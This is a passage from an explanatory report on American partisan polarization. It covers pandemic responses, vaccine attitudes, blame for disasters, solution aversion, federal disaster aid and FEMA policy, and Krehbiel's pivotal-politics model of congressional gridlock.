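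The 92–6 vote in December is especially informative because Republicans and Democrats had by then disagreed about masks for most of a year. Less than three months later, every Republican who voted on the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan opposed it. Views of the virus had hardly changed in that time, but Democrats now held the presidency and both chambers, and could use the special budget procedure to avoid a cloture vote. Ten Republican senators offered a plan of about $618 billion, but Democrats decided not to shrink their bill by two-thirds for votes they didn't need. Republicans also objected to the size of the package and to its $350 billion for state and local governments.

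The relief votes are therefore a poor measure of public fear of the virus. Governors, mayors and school boards made most of the disputed rules on masks, closures and gatherings. Congress never passed a national mask requirement or created a commission to investigate the pandemic.

### Deaths before and after vaccines

Comparing death rates in Republican and Democratic places is difficult because the virus reached them at different times. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* divides the year beginning in February 2020 into three periods. In the first, deaths were concentrated in Democratic-leaning urban counties with many international connections. Between May and September, the worst-hit places were Republican counties with large Hispanic and Black populations. From October to February, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates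 up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, even after adjustment for several measures of social vulnerability.

By April 2020, COVID-19 had hit Democratic-leaning areas harder, so data ending then would make voting Democratic look like a risk factor. Comparisons between states have the same problem. *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths* adjusts for population density, age, poverty, race and general health. Its hypothesis was that Republican-led states would do better at first because many Democratic governors led states with international hubs.

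Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz avoided part of this problem by studying people instead of places. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), they matched 538,159 deaths between March 2020 and December 2021 to voter registration records. They then estimated how far deaths among each party's voters exceeded the number expected from earlier patterns, accounting for age and place of residence.

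Before all adults could get a vaccine, Republican and Democratic voters had similar excess death rates. The Republican rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, which was within the margin of uncertainty. After May 1, 2021, it was 7.7 points higher, or 43 percent above the Democratic rate. The gap was wider in counties with lower vaccination rates. This timing suggests that differences in vaccination were the main cause, although the data didn't include individuals' vaccination status. Most of the gap came from Ohio, so its size may not apply to the whole country.

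A year of different habits made little measurable difference among these voters, although the county comparisons found large differences. One possible reason is that the counties differed in ways the adjustments missed. Another is that distancing protects neighbors of both parties, so a person's risk depends partly on how careful the rest of the town is. A vaccine mostly protects the person who receives it, so its effects are easier to see when researchers compare individuals.

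*The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, which uses a survey that has followed a group of Americans since adolescence, found that the relationship between ideology and mortality became consistently significant only after 2020. But ideology had already become a better predictor of health during the 2010s, so COVID-19 may not explain the whole change.

### Did the leaders cause the divide?

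The parties' voters might have diverged even without politicians' influence. Republicans were more likely to live in places that the virus reached late, where closing a restaurant cost the owner a great deal and seemed to protect nobody. Many of them already disliked government orders, which could have led them to doubt the danger, a tendency psychologists call solution aversion. Politicians may also have been following their voters, a possibility Hetherington and Nelson raised about opposition leaders who fall silent during a rally.

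The statistical controls in the phone studies make geography a less likely explanation, but they can't separate a leader's influence from the preferences of the people who chose that leader. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2020) offers a better comparison, between similar voters who heard different messages. Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity both hosted popular evening shows on Fox News for politically similar audiences. Carlson warned about the virus from early February, while Hannity dismissed the danger until late that month. Hannity's viewers changed their behavior later than other Fox viewers, and places with relatively more exposure to his show had more cases and deaths in the following weeks. The death estimates depend on assumptions about why people in some places watched one show more than the other. Still, dislike of government can't easily explain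 a difference between two conservative audiences.

In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) started from Zaller's claim that opinion on prominent issues polarizes unless political leaders agree. They examined politicians' social media posts, internet searches and a national survey in Canada during the first weeks of the pandemic. They found no member of Parliament from any party playing down the virus. People in Conservative-voting towns searched for information about it roughly as much as people in other towns, and party had little to do with whether people took it seriously.

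This is what the cue theory predicts, but Canada also had public health insurance, a later outbreak and an electorate that was already less divided. The consensus also didn't fully last. *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites studies in which Liberal supporters complied with health guidelines more than supporters of the Conservatives or the populist People's Party. The People's Party campaigned against restrictions in 2021, so this later divide could be more evidence for the theory. It could also mean that agreement among leaders only delays a divide that would have formed among voters anyway.

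*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* summarizes several experiments, which can isolate the effect of a cue more cleanly. Geoffrey Cohen showed in 2003 that people judge a policy by which party supports it, without realizing it. Hill and Huber told people how each party in Congress had voted on a bill, and the participants moved toward their own party's position. But Kevin Mullinix, who varied how important an issue was to people and how polarized it was, found in 2015 that the public doesn't follow its party blindly. If people rely less on cues when an issue matters to them, they should rely on them least when their own lives are at stake, which makes the persistent partisan gap among high-risk Americans more surprising.

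Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) pose the most serious challenge to the usual account in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Their experiment used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message they read. If loyalty makes people reject unwelcome arguments, the message should have persuaded these participants less.

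Arguments against a party leader's position persuaded supporters who had seen that position about as much as they persuaded everyone else. The leader's position did influence attitudes, as MIT Sloan (2023) reported, but it didn't lead people to discount the opposing argument. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes the leader's cue and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence that people combined. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis independently and got the same results.

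These results are difficult to reconcile with the second step of Zaller's model, in which a cue helps partisans recognize and resist the other side's message. They fit the first step much better. Voters who accept most of what they hear will still drift apart if they hear different things, as many Americans did in 2020. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that the gap persisted partly because party affected what information people acquired. Participants in the experiment were certain to read the opposing argument, while voters outside it were not. The experiment also left out the supporting arguments that friendly media usually add to a leader's position, so it may understate what a sustained campaign can do. The results are fairly hopeful in practice, since a good argument can still persuade the other party's voters if it reaches them.

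### From COVID-19 shots to childhood vaccines

Republican voters' response to the COVID-19 vaccines is hard to explain if voters simply follow their leader. Republican politicians had good reason to praise the vaccines, which companies developed with help from the Trump administration's Operation Warp Speed. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* examines 14,519 tweets by state and federal legislators between February and December 2020, and finds Republicans more likely to celebrate the vaccine's rapid development. Yet Republican voters were less likely to get vaccinated. When Trump recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed.

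By then the Biden administration was the vaccine's main promoter, and many conservative commentators and officials were attacking the vaccine or the mandates. Trump had helped to create his supporters' belief that others exaggerated the danger, but he couldn't necessarily reverse it, because they had been hearing it for a year and he was one source among many.

Republican doubts later extended to older vaccines. Bloomberg Government's *Republican Support for Key Childhood Vaccines Is Backsliding* (2025), citing Pew surveys, reported that the share of Republicans who thought the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine outweighed its risks fell from 91 percent in 2016 to 78 percent in 2025. Among Democrats it was 92 percent in 2025. Much of the change came before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, became Trump's health secretary in February 2025. In Pew's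 surveys, Republican support for requiring the MMR vaccine in public schools dropped from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023, and Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) found that it was still falling.

The size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| MMR-type vaccines are safe for children (Reuters/Ipsos, February 2026) | 92% | 81% |
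| Schools should require vaccines (Reuters/Ipsos, February 2026) | About 90% | About 67% |
| Highly confident that childhood vaccines are effective (Pew, October 2025) | 80% | 48% |
| Vaccinating children is "extremely important" (Gallup, October 2026) | About 67% | 27% |

Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026) noted that the safety figures had hardly changed since 2020. The 19th (2025) reported Pew's figures on effectiveness. The gap in the table is widest on Gallup's question, partly because Gallup's figures count only the strongest answer, so the 27 percent excludes Republicans who call vaccination "very important." But the same question found almost no gap in 2001, when 66 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans chose the strongest answer, according to WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds*. Almost all of the change over those 25 years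 was among Republicans.

Support for childhood vaccination shows some signs of recovery. The share of all adults who call it extremely important rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in October 2026, and support for government requirements rose from 51 to 56 percent. Gallup finished that survey about a month before the Pan American Health Organization announced that the United States had lost its measles elimination status, so the results don't reflect voters' reactions to the news.

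Republican leaders who want to loosen vaccine rules also face a divided party. When Florida moved to end its vaccine mandates in 2025, a poll for Senate Republicans, which Axios' *Scoop* (2025) obtained, found that half of Republican respondents at least somewhat supported the decision, compared with 17 percent of Democrats. But 60 percent of Republicans also agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines far outweigh any risks. Some Republicans evidently support the vaccines but oppose the mandates, much as religious conservatives did with the HPV vaccine in 2006.

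Democrats respond to who is in charge too. In January 2026 the Trump administration cut several vaccines from its list of those recommended for all children. Surveys by KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC for vaccine information had fallen by 9 points in a few months, to 55 percent. Among Republicans it was 43 percent, even though their own party now ran the agency. Democrats had reason to trust the CDC less, since many medical experts opposed the changes to its advice. But both parties trusted the agency in March 2020, and the loss of that trust will make it harder for the CDC to persuade either of them in the next epidemic.

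President Trump has since ordered further changes, including splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots given over several visits. KFF reported in October 2026 that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines was still high in both parties, but that about half of parents wrongly believed spacing vaccines out is healthier for children. Those parents may be receptive to this change whatever their party.

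The hepatitis B vaccine, Kahan's example of a quiet success, was among those the administration removed from the routine schedule. In a KFF survey that January, 85 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans were confident that it was safe. That 24-point gap is about the same as the one for HPV vaccination. Medical Economics' *Most parents trust core childhood vaccines, question flu and COVID shots* (2025) describes a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of Democratic parents and 51 percent of Republican parents said their child had received the HPV vaccine or would. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. But Kahan warned in 2013 that treating childhood vaccines as a partisan issue could make them one, and hepatitis B had far more protection from politics than COVID-19 ever did.

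## How partisans assign blame for floods, fires and hurricanes

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people, many of them in New Orleans, where the levees failed. Both parties had much more to gain from disputing who was responsible than they had after the attacks of September 11. A Democratic mayor, a Democratic governor and federal agencies under a Republican president had shared the work of evacuation and rescue, so voters of either party could find a failure on the other side.

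People who watch the same disaster can come to disagree about it because they blame the other party's officials. They can also disagree because of solution aversion, in which dislike of a remedy leads people to doubt the problem. Disputes about blame may fade once the officials leave office, but solution aversion can return with every bill that proposes the same remedy.

### Who was to blame for Katrina

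In May 2006 the political scientists Malhotra and Kuo asked Americans to rank seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some participants learned each official's party, some learned each official's job, and some learned both. START, a terrorism research consortium that lists the project, reports a sample of 397 adults. The sample was national because people far from Hurricane Katrina had also formed judgments about how officials handled it.

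Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party, while job titles led them to make more principled judgments, based on what each official was supposed to do. This makes sense if few people recognized the names. Someone who reads only that Michael Brown is a Republican has little else to judge him by, but if they learn that he ran FEMA, they can ask whether the agency did its job.

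In *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, Malhotra (2008) also found that Republicans and Democrats changed their answers in the same direction when they learned the officials' jobs. They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have in general, but learning the jobs didn't increase their disagreement. They apparently shared some idea of what a governor or a FEMA director owes the public.

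The experiment split fewer than 400 people among several versions of the question, so it could easily have missed small differences between the parties. It also gave people neutral job descriptions, whereas real officials argue about what their jobs were. *Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) found that national politicians successfully presented the poor response to Katrina as the state's fault, although the size of the effect depended on people's existing views. So information about who was responsible can reduce partisan blame, but after a disaster much of that information comes from people trying to avoid blame.

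Katrina did lead to a reform that both parties supported. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA more authority and required its head to have experience in emergency management, which Brown had lacked when he joined the agency. The reform was fairly easy to accept because it cost little and neither party had a long-standing objection to it.

### When people dislike the remedy

For decades, many Republicans have opposed remedies for climate change such as carbon taxes and emissions rules. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested whether this opposition affects what people believe about climate science.

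In one experiment (Duke University, 2014), participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, along with a policy to address the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted the statement. When it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55 percent did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' acceptance. Troy Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

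A similar experiment on air pollution found that people who strongly favored free markets were more willing to accept that it posed health risks when the proposed remedy fit that view. Campbell and Kay also tested for solution aversion among liberals, using violence by home intruders. Supporters of gun control considered such violence more serious when the proposed remedy was compatible with gun control than when it was looser gun laws. Gun-rights supporters tended to show the opposite pattern, though less clearly.

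Ignorance of the science doesn't easily explain these results, because the scientific claim stayed the same while the remedy changed. But some people may have answered as a protest against a carbon tax, and would have given a different forecast if money had depended on it. Even with the more appealing remedy, 45 percent of Republicans rejected the statement, so solution aversion explains only part of their skepticism.

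After a flood or a fire, solution aversion can also divide people over local remedies. A homeowner who expects an unwelcome ban on building near the shore has a reason to call the last flood a freak event. People who oppose logging have a similar reason to doubt that overgrown forests made a fire worse. Everyone can see that the disaster happened, so they disagree about its cause and how likely it is to happen again.

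### Does living through a disaster change minds?

People who have fled a fire may care less about their party's position on what caused it. A Pew Research Center survey (2022) offers some support for this. About 71 percent of Americans said their community had experienced at least one of five kinds of extreme weather in the past year. Among them, majorities in both parties thought climate change had contributed at least a little, though Democrats were more likely to say it had contributed a lot.

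Votes are a more demanding test, because a person can connect a fire with climate change and still refuse to pay for a remedy. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020), in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, studied California ballot measures that imposed costs to protect the climate. Because fires reached different places at different times, the researchers could estimate how a recent nearby fire affected the vote. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people within 5 kilometers of a recent fire, enough to decide a close referendum. The effect was near zero beyond 15 kilometers.

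Almost all of the increase came in Democratic-voting areas. In Republican-dominated areas, a fire had almost no effect on the vote. Hazlett and Mildenberger conclude that experience makes people more willing to act mainly where voters already believe in climate change.

Their data describe places rather than individuals, so it is uncertain who changed their minds. Some of the new support in Democratic areas could have come from Republicans living there. In Republican areas, where the fire had no effect on support, residents may have seen no link between the fire and the climate, or they may have accepted the link but disliked the measure. Solution aversion in the strict sense applies only if dislike of the measure made them doubt the link.

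Other studies disagree about whether experience matters at all. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, reviewed 73 papers and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect. The results depended partly on how researchers measured experience. Of 32 papers that asked people whether they had experienced unusual weather or its effects, 27 found that reported experience was related to opinions about climate change. Findings from papers that used weather records were much less consistent.

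This is probably because opinions also affect what people report. Several of the studies found that people already worried about warming were more likely to think they had experienced it. But residents of Oklahoma could detect unusual temperatures and rainfall in their area, even though their politics biased their answers.

Case studies of single disasters have also produced mixed results. Howe and colleagues cite studies of a flood in Boulder, Colorado, and a drought in the Midwest that found no effect on climate opinions. In New Jersey, exposure to a hurricane predicted support for candidates who favored climate action. A study of four communities hit by tornadoes or wildfires found that living close to the damage didn't predict people's views, but feeling harmed by it did. The severity of the experience may matter more than distance, though people's politics may also influence whether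 they feel harmed.

People's beliefs about what caused extreme weather predict their views better than whether they lived through it. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) found that people who blamed climate change for extreme weather supported climate policies more, while exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support. An American study, *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, measured how much attention people paid to carbon emissions compared with financial information. Those who blamed climate change for extreme weather paid more attention to emissions, but measured exposure to such weather made no significant difference.

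These are correlations, and people who like climate policies may blame climate change for the weather partly because they like the policies. Still, the pattern suggests why worse weather hasn't produced agreement. Howe (2021), in *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion*, thinks extreme weather may reinforce the views of people who are already worried, while unconcerned people misperceive it or attribute it to something else. Extreme weather has even less effect on laws. Grossmann (2023), in *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, discusses research by Sam Rowan, who found that disasters and unusual temperatures don't seem to lead to climate reforms at any level of government. Similarly, Nohrstedt and colleagues found that unusually severe disasters did not lead countries to prepare better.

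### What happens when politicians mention the climate

If people who blame climate change for a disaster also tend to support climate policy, politicians who want such policies might be expected to link disasters to climate change. In *Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution*, Hai and Perlman (2022) examined congressional press releases and found that members had become only slightly more willing to make that link.

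Their survey experiment suggests a reason for this caution. When a politician linked wildfires to climate change, Republicans saw the politician as less able to deal with weather-related disasters. They also became less supportive of efforts to protect against similar future disasters, including efforts that don't require anyone to cut emissions.

This gives a governor who needs Republican votes to fund firebreaks a reason not to mention climate change. But voters then hear less about why fires are getting worse, and the case for reducing emissions becomes harder to make. An accurate cue from political elites can therefore still weaken support for a remedy.

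### Biased reasoning or different trust?

People who reject a scientist's statement may be reasoning soundly but trust the scientist less than others do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can distinguish low trust from bad reasoning.

Suppose that two voters, Ruth and Carl, each see a 50 percent chance that warming made a local flood worse. A scientist then says on television that it did. Ruth thinks the scientist would say this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. Her new estimate is:

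(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 82 percent

Carl thinks the scientist would say it 60 percent of the time if it were true and 90 percent of the time if it were false. His new estimate is:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 percent

Ruth and Carl started with the same belief, heard the same statement and applied the same rule correctly, but they are now 42 points apart.

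Carl's view of the scientist is stranger than ordinary distrust, though. If he thought the scientist would blame warming 90 percent of the time whatever the truth, he would learn nothing from the statement and stay at 50 percent. To move below 50, he has to think the statement is more likely when it is false. He might believe that careful experts are reluctant to speak about real effects, while activists rush to speak to the media when the evidence is weak. Simple distrust can therefore explain why one voter moves and another doesn't, but not why they move in opposite directions.

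Carl could also reach 40 percent through biased reasoning, by weighing the evidence according to whether he likes its conclusion. One way to distinguish this bias from a sincere difference in trust is to have the scientist deny that warming worsened the flood. If Carl's assumptions are sincere, he expects a denial 40 percent of the time when warming did worsen the flood and only 10 percent of the time when it didn't, so a denial should raise his estimate to 80 percent. If he instead treats the denial as further proof that warming was harmless, a difference in trust can't explain his reasoning, because he would lower his estimate whatever the scientist said.

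Researchers can also ask people how reliable they think a source is before showing them its message, then check whether their beliefs change by the amount their answers imply. Or they can vary the proposed remedy and keep everything else the same. A carbon tax doesn't change how much the planet has already warmed, so mentioning one shouldn't change anyone's estimate of that warming. Campbell and Kay's experiments come close to this test and are good evidence of bias, but they aren't conclusive, because a Republican who reads about a carbon tax may guess that a political opponent wrote the statement and trust it less for that reason. The test would be stronger if a source that Republicans already trusted gave the forecast and someone else proposed the remedy.

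Other evidence suggests that bias is weaker than it looks. In Malhotra's experiment, voters in both parties shifted their opinions in the same direction when they learned what officials' jobs were. In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment, people did not discount an argument because their party's leader disagreed with it. But a voter may have come to distrust climate scientists over the years because he disliked what they told him, and a single experiment would record this as honest distrust.

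If Carl distrusts the messenger, a Republican fire chief or a farmer might persuade him where the scientist couldn't. If he objects to the remedy, a different messenger won't help much, and legislators would do better to pass flood protection separately from carbon taxes.

### The Hurricane Sandy vote

Congress usually passes relief money by wide margins, but the aid for Hurricane Sandy, which hit New Jersey and New York in October 2012, was an exception.

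| Aid package | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, September 2005, $51.8 billion | 410–11 | 97–0 |
| Hurricane Sandy, January 2013, about $50 billion | 241–180 | 62–36 |
| Hurricane Helene and other disasters, December 2024, about $100 billion within a spending law | 366–34 | 85–11 |

In the House, 192 Democrats and 49 Republicans voted for the Sandy package, while 179 Republicans and one Democrat voted against it. All 36 senators who opposed it were Republicans. Congress had approved a similar sum ten days after Katrina, but the Sandy money took three months, partly because Speaker John Boehner canceled a vote in early January. New Jersey's Republican governor, Chris Christie, publicly blamed him for the delay.

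Few opponents denied that the storm was serious. They objected to borrowing the money and to spending on long-term projects or on places Sandy had not touched. An amendment to cover part of the cost by cutting other programs failed 162 to 258. The president's party mattered, since a Republican had asked for the Katrina money and a Democrat asked for the Sandy money, but Republicans had also won the House in 2010 on promises to cut spending. It is impossible to tell from the two votes how much each factor contributed to the change.

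Republicans' positions on disaster aid still depended partly on geography. Republicans from New York and New Jersey fought for the Sandy package. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas voted against it, then sought federal help after Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, arguing that the Sandy bill had been full of unrelated spending. A party can more easily oppose aid for a region that few of its members represent.

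### Conditions on aid for the Los Angeles fires

The Eaton and Palisades fires destroyed thousands of homes in and around Los Angeles in January 2025. President Trump blamed Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and California's water policy. Some hydrants in Pacific Palisades had run dry, but water officials attributed this to extreme demand on the local system. Republican leaders then used the accusation of mismanagement to justify conditions on aid. Speaker Mike Johnson said there should probably be some, and Trump said he wanted California to release more water and require voters to show identification, which had no connection with the fires.

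Federal disaster money comes through two main channels. Under a 1988 law, the Stafford Act, a governor asks the president to declare a disaster, and FEMA then helps pay for emergency work, public repairs and the immediate needs of survivors. Congress provides extra money for long-term rebuilding, usually after the White House requests it. A president can therefore delay aid without a vote by slowing FEMA's payments or declining to send Congress a request.

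After the Los Angeles fires, Trump sent federal resources early to speed debris removal, and local leaders thanked him. But California Governor Gavin Newsom's request for $33.9 billion in recovery money made no progress. The Los Angeles Times' *Bass, Barger meet with Trump to push for L.A. fire recovery funds* (2026) described a standoff that had lasted a year by April 2026. It included a lawsuit over stalled funds and a dispute about whether the federal government should have a say in local rebuilding permits. Trump had called Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass "incompetent" and blamed her city for slow permits. Bass and Kathryn Barger, a county supervisor, nevertheless described their meeting with him that month as very positive.

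Two months later the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in urgent funding, mostly to cover the costs of the Iran war. The request included $11.1 billion for farmers and $500 million for construction and restoration in Washington, but nothing for the Los Angeles fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump budget request omits funds for L.A. fire relief* (2026). California's two Democratic senators accused Trump of punishing the state for not voting for him. His budget director said the administration was open to discussing other urgent matters.

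FEMA's payments were also slow. In May 2026 the governor's office said that more than $732 million had cleared FEMA's regional office but still needed approval from the Department of Homeland Security (EIN Presswire, *Governor requests extension of FEMA disaster funding*, 2026). By August, according to state figures, California had submitted more than $1.5 billion in claims and FEMA had committed $37 million, about 2.5 percent (Random Lengths News, *California Briefs*, 2026). These numbers come from one side of the dispute. Some submitted claims may still have needed review, but that wouldn't explain why work that FEMA's regional staff had already approved was still awaiting approval in Washington.

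### Is the administration favoring Republican states?

In his first year back in office, Trump approved 23 percent of disaster requests from Democratic-led states and 89 percent from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators, according to a Politico analysis cited in Public News Service's *Colorado extreme weather survivor urges new Congress to act* (2026). A separate Associated Press analysis found that approvals were taking longer and that Democratic-led states received a disproportionate share of denials, as Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) reported in July.

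Differences in the requests themselves could explain some of the gap. Republican states would deserve more approvals if they had suffered worse storms or had asked only when the damage was great. The fairest test would compare requests with similar damage per resident, a measure FEMA has long used. Only very large differences in damage would explain a gap of 66 points.

Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won't help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026) reports that FEMA refused to help individual Texans after the floods, including some who had also lost property in the previous year's deadly floods. Texas has a Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had served on Trump's panel to overhaul FEMA, so the refusal is easier to explain as part of a general cutback than as political punishment. However, FEMA did agree to help some local governments in Texas, and a general cutback can still fall more heavily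 on Democratic states.

The timing of some payments added to the suspicion of favoritism. Four days before the November 2026 midterms, the administration released some long-withheld aid for California and Minnesota. Most of it went to projects in areas represented by two Republican congressmen, according to a Washington Sun report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Unlocks Disaster Funds for GOP Districts* (2026). Presidents of both parties like to take credit for disaster money before elections, so the release may reflect campaigning more than hostility to the two states.

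### The future of FEMA

In January 2025 Trump suggested eliminating FEMA. That May the administration fired the agency's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, a day after he told Congress that eliminating it would not be in the public's interest. Hamilton later returned as Trump's nominee and in August 2026 became FEMA's first permanent administrator of the president's second term, according to *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026).

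The debate has since moved from whether FEMA should exist to how much it should do. In May 2026, Trump's review panel recommended that state and local governments lead disaster response, and Hamilton has told state officials that they need their own financial reserves. A reasonable argument for this is that states expecting federal money have less reason to restrict building in dangerous places or save for the next storm. But few states are ready for the change. Texas pays only $37 million of its $1.9 billion emergency response budget for 2027, about 2 percent, and federal money covers the rest. An analysis reported by CBS News in *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* found that the panel's plan would limit survivors' access to aid.

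In Congress, the division over FEMA is less clearly partisan. Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Transportation Committee, and Rick Larsen of Washington, its senior Democrat, jointly sponsored a bill to overhaul the agency. *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (Davidson, 2026) reported that their committee approved the bill in 2025, but that it had not received a floor vote when they renewed their push the following July. Local governments endorsed the bill, while senators tried to influence changes from within the agency, according to *FEMA reform pushed by committee chair* (Sowers, 2026).

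Democrats have since opposed the administration's plans more openly. In October 2026 Hamilton sent FEMA employees a memo on making states less reliant on the agency. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada and 11 colleagues responded the next month with a resolution against shifting disaster response to the states (NewsBreak, *Nevada U.S. Senator Jacky Rosen, Democrat Colleagues Introduce Resolution*, 2026). If defending FEMA becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans who like the Graves–Larsen bill may find it harder to support.

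Newsom has reduced his request to $12.98 billion, less than two-fifths of the original. On November 17 he met leaders of both parties in Washington and asked them to include it in the year's last spending bill, alongside aid for North Carolina, West Virginia and Hawaii, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Takes $12.98 Billion LA Wildfire Recovery Request to Congress* (2026). Combining the requests makes sense because it gives some Republicans a reason to vote for a bill that also sends money to Los Angeles.

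Federal funding runs out after December 11. In early December, negotiators were discussing a temporary extension of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Congress could pass it without new disaster aid. Bills this Congress leaves unfinished will expire in January, as the Senate's first Sandy package did in 2013 when the House adjourned without voting on it.

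## Why Congress can stall when most voters agree

In early 2024, a year after a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, a rail safety bill had about 58 likely supporters in the 100-member Senate, which had still not voted on it. The rules of Congress explain this better than partisan blame or solution aversion, since the bill had sponsors from both parties. Those rules let a minority stop a bill that most legislators and voters support, even after a disaster has moved that minority closer to the majority's position.

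### Policies on a line

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. According to a summary on adambrown.info, he wanted to explain why gridlock is common but not constant, and why laws almost always pass with votes from members of both parties.

His model places all possible policies on a line, which might run from the strictest rail safety rules to the loosest. Each legislator has a favorite point on the line and votes for whichever of two policies is nearer to it. The median legislator, whose favorite point is in the middle of the chamber's, proposes a bill, which must then get past any filibuster or veto.

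The outcome depends on the pivots, the legislators whose votes decide whether a bill clears a given threshold. The 100 senators can be ranked from the one who wants the strictest rules to the one who wants the loosest. A bill to tighten the rules needs 60 votes for cloture, so the pivot is the 60th senator. If that senator prefers the bill to the existing rules, the 59 stricter senators do too. If the president vetoes the bill, an override takes 67 votes when everyone is present, so the pivot becomes the 67th senator.

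Suppose policies are scored from 0 (the strictest rules) to 100 (the loosest). Existing policy is at 70, and the median senator prefers 50.

| Cloture pivot's favorite policy | Strictest law the pivot will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | A law at about 50 |
| 65 | 60 | A law at about 60 |
| 72 | Nothing stricter than 70 | Policy stays at 70 |
| 80 | Nothing stricter than 70 | Policy stays at 70 |

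If the pivotal senator is at 60, existing policy at 70 and a new law at 50 are equally far from their position, so the median senator can get roughly what they want. If the pivotal senator is at 80, they already find the rules too strict and will block any tightening, even if 59 senators want it.

If a disaster moves this pivot from 80 to 72, the senator has become much more worried about trains but still thinks the rules are slightly too strict, so nothing passes. If it moves the pivot to 65 instead, Congress passes a law at about 60. Senate opinion can therefore shift a long way without producing a law, and a little more movement can then change policy considerably.

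Loosening the rules also takes 60 votes, and the pivot is then the 41st senator from the strict end. If the 41st senator is at 40 and the 60th is at 80, no bill can displace an existing policy between 40 and 80, a range called the gridlock interval. According to a lecture on the model (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2020), moderate policies are hard to move, and when policy does swing, it often swings dramatically. With the pivot at 80, for example, Congress can't change a policy at 70 but can move one at 100 all the way to 60.

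The lecture also uses family leave to show how a veto can cause gridlock. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Congress failed to override him. Bill Clinton signed one in 1993, soon after taking office. An election had ended the gridlock by replacing the president, and few legislators had to change their minds.

### How a disaster can break gridlock

In this model, a disaster can lead to a law by changing what legislators want, by showing that existing policy is worse than they believed, or by making them worse off if they block a change.

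The pivotal senator who moves from 80 to 65 has changed preferences. A move this large is most likely when the senator had no firm position before the disaster, or when trusted allies also change their minds.

A new law can also pass without any change in senators' preferences if they learn that the existing rules are weaker than they thought. Suppose investigators find that railroads rush their inspections so badly that the rules are really at 90, not 70. A pivot at 80 will now accept a law as strict as 70, even though that law would only provide the protection everybody thought they already had.

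Finally, voters may punish a senator for blocking a bill. For a pivotal senator at 80, a law at 60 is 10 points worse than existing policy at 70. If the senator fears the punishment more than that 10-point loss, the bill passes even though no one has changed their views on rail policy. This pressure probably fades faster than new knowledge does. News 5 Cleveland compared the rail safety bill to gun reform after mass shootings, and reported that its sponsor, Ohio Democratic Senator Sherrod Brown, worried that a long debate would make it harder to pass.

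A disaster can also widen the gridlock interval. If party leaders disagree about what happened and their senators follow them, the median senator might move from 50 to 45 while the pivot moves from 72 to 80. The majority would then want a stricter law than before but be less likely to pass one.

### Leaders and lobbyists

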